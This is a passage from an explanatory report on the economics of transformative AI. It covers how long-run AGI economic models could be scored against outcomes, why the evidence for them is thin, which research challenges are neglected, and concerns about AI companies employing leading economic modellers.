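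Climate modelling shows what a mature field can do. Research groups around the world run their models on the same inputs and publish the results together. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues evaluated 17 projections of global temperature that scientists had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after the team allowed for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other outside influences.

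Economists could score AI models in the same way. Suppose a forecaster uses the inputs from the substantial 2030 scenario, where AI does or helps with 12% of all work, and predicts a productivity gain of about 3.2%. In 2030, AI turns out to be involved in only 4% of work and raises productivity by 1.1%. The prediction was about three times too high, but with 4% in place of 12%, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.45, which is also about 1.1%. The error came from overestimating how much people would use AI, not from the formula.

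This would be hard because economists can't observe how the economy would have developed without AI, so they would have to estimate how much of the productivity gain AI caused. Climate scientists have a similar problem with natural variation, but they can rely on physical laws that stay the same as the planet warms, whereas the elasticity of substitution between people and machines could change as the machines improve.

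Macroeconomics is a less encouraging comparison. Macroeconomic modellers get new data every quarter, and central banks regularly compare their forecasts with results, yet most modellers failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. A model can do well for years in ordinary conditions and then fail in unusual ones, and AGI would be far more unusual than a banking crisis.

### Why the evidence is so thin

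The most basic cause is that no economy has run on AGI. Researchers can study how chatbots affect accountants, but the long-run models are about what happens when human workers are no longer needed. More studies of today's AI would improve the near-term models much more than the long-run ones.

Past technologies don't settle the matter either. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AGI would transform society mostly disagree about how technological change works in general. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but thinks that each is replaced by one that improves even faster. A sceptic can look at the same history and expect AI to level off without a successor.

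Such extrapolations can go badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and worked out a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. Adams later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Predictions can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about how fast computer chips improve. Chip companies adopted it as a target, which helped make it come true. Conversely, if a model that predicted high unemployment led a government to slow automation, unemployment might stay low and the model would appear to have failed. To score it fairly, researchers would have to work out what would have happened without the policy.

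Unclear definitions of AGI make this worse, because a study that supports one team's model may be irrelevant to a team that defines AGI differently.

Many economists have also seemed reluctant to assume AGI, judging by the organisers' request at the 2025 NBER conference and the answers to Karger and colleagues' survey. Some of this caution is reasonable, since technologies often disappoint, but it meant that for years few economists studied what would happen if machines could do everything.

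The field is also immature because economists and computer scientists lack shared knowledge. Epoch AI's researchers see a large gap in economists' understanding of AI, while Sarma and colleagues consider computer scientists poorly equipped to predict how a technology spreads through an economy. A good model needs both kinds of expertise, and GATE was partly an attempt to bring the two groups together.

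Mathematical problems can also limit what a model includes. Epoch AI left AI's effect on general research out of GATE partly because including it would often make future consumption infinite, and it is hard to compare one infinite future with another when solving the model's planning problem. Economists could add limits on energy, heat and raw materials to keep growth finite, but then they would have to estimate those limits too.

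### Nine challenges, unevenly covered

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the economics of transformative AI into nine "Grand Challenges". Modellers have paid much more attention to some than to others:

| Challenge | State of the modelling |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Many models, with rival results |
| Innovation | Well-developed theory, but uncertain returns to AI research |
| Income distribution | Many models of wages, fewer of who owns the machines |
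| Decision-making power | A few models and several verbal arguments |
| Geoeconomics | Models of races between countries, but little on who gains from trade in AI |
| Information flows | Very little, apart from side points such as Ova's on news feeds |
| Safety risks | Several models that assume the probability of disaster |
| Human well-being | Mostly measured as consumption and length of life |
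| Transition dynamics | Detailed scenarios to 2030, but few for the years after |

The gap in political modelling also weakens the economic results. Models of long-run wages usually assume that owners keep their property, that people can trade freely and that governments don't ban machines from most jobs. If AGI changed who holds power, any of these assumptions could fail.

Political models are also harder to calibrate. Economists get new employment figures every month, but revolutions and coups are rare and have many causes.

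### When AI companies employ the modellers

AI companies now employ several of the field's leading modellers. Tiku (2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*) reports that between May and July, Google hired Imas, and Anthropic hired Jones and Korinek. All three are on leave from their universities. Korinek had already advised Anthropic as a member of its economic council (UVA Darden, 2025), and now leads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI.

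Companies may hold back results they dislike. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of several AI companies, told Tiku that former academics had sent him papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check this.

A better-documented case is that of Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports, based on unnamed sources who spoke to the magazine WIRED, that he was frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

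Companies can influence research without blocking it. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that the possibility of a job at an AI company already narrows what researchers study and recommend. The field is especially vulnerable to this because only a few people know these models well, whereas if a company hires three chemists, thousands of others can check their work.

Grants can create similar problems. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until OpenAI announced a model's results on the test. Working outside an AI company therefore doesn't guarantee independence, though this episode had nothing to do with GATE.

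It is hard to say which way a company's interests would bias a model. The company might prefer a forecast of small job losses, to reassure workers and politicians, or one of large effects, to convince investors that its product will transform the economy. Anthropic published an extreme scenario in which cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth, so it doesn't suppress every alarming result, but AI is also enormously valuable in that scenario.

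The choices most open to bias are the ones that data can't settle, such as the elasticity of capital supply in the 2030 scenarios. Korinek and colleagues publish results for several values, so readers can judge for themselves. Outsiders can't do this for studies that a company never publishes.

The strongest argument for working inside these companies is access to data. Only Anthropic has full records of what people do with Claude, and the 2030 scenarios use those records to estimate how many tasks AI affects. AI companies are also best placed to measure how much of their own research AI does. Molly Kinder, who leads an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident the new hires would push for the release of more data. She also said the public would lose out if the hires couldn't speak freely.

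Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that researchers can't tell from records of chatbot use whether a company is about to replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent. To learn that, they would have to watch the company redesign its work. Payroll records, government statistics and METR's trials therefore provide a check on the AI companies' figures and also measure things those companies can't see.

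Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But independent researchers will still need the companies' data. Companies could reasonably compromise by giving outside teams access under rules that protect users' privacy but don't let the companies veto the results.

### Old theory, new questions

Only part of the field is immature, because the theory behind it is well established. Hulten's theorem and Zeira's model of automation are decades old, and economists have used and criticised them in many other settings. Research on how ideas drive growth also began long before anyone applied it to AGI. The assumption that machines can do nearly everything is newer and less tested.

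Some results also need no data from an AGI economy. For example, future data could show that the conditions of Restrepo's theorem about total wages don't hold, but they can't disprove the theorem itself. The theorem is already useful because anyone who expects total wages to collapse has to explain which condition will fail.

Researchers can also make progress by comparing models. For example, they can work out with pen and paper why knowing more about rivals is dangerous in one race model and helpful in another. But they can't use this method to answer questions that depend on the size of a number, such as how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns.

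Research is growing fast. Recent work includes the NBER volume edited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have economic research teams.

The subject is no longer a fringe interest. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published an open letter (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for urgent work on the economics of AI and on policies to steer it. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the letter. Two days later it had almost 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

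The signatories agree that the question is urgent, but they don't endorse any particular model. Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the smallest, signed alongside people who expect far larger effects. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. Cunningham compared the current state of knowledge to "driving in the fog".

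More papers won't make the field mature unless some of them test the earlier ones. Academics usually get more credit for a new model than for rerunning someone else's, so funders may have to pay for replication directly. They could start with the models governments are most likely to use, such as the 2030 scenarios, and ask a team with no ties to AI companies to rebuild them from the published equations.
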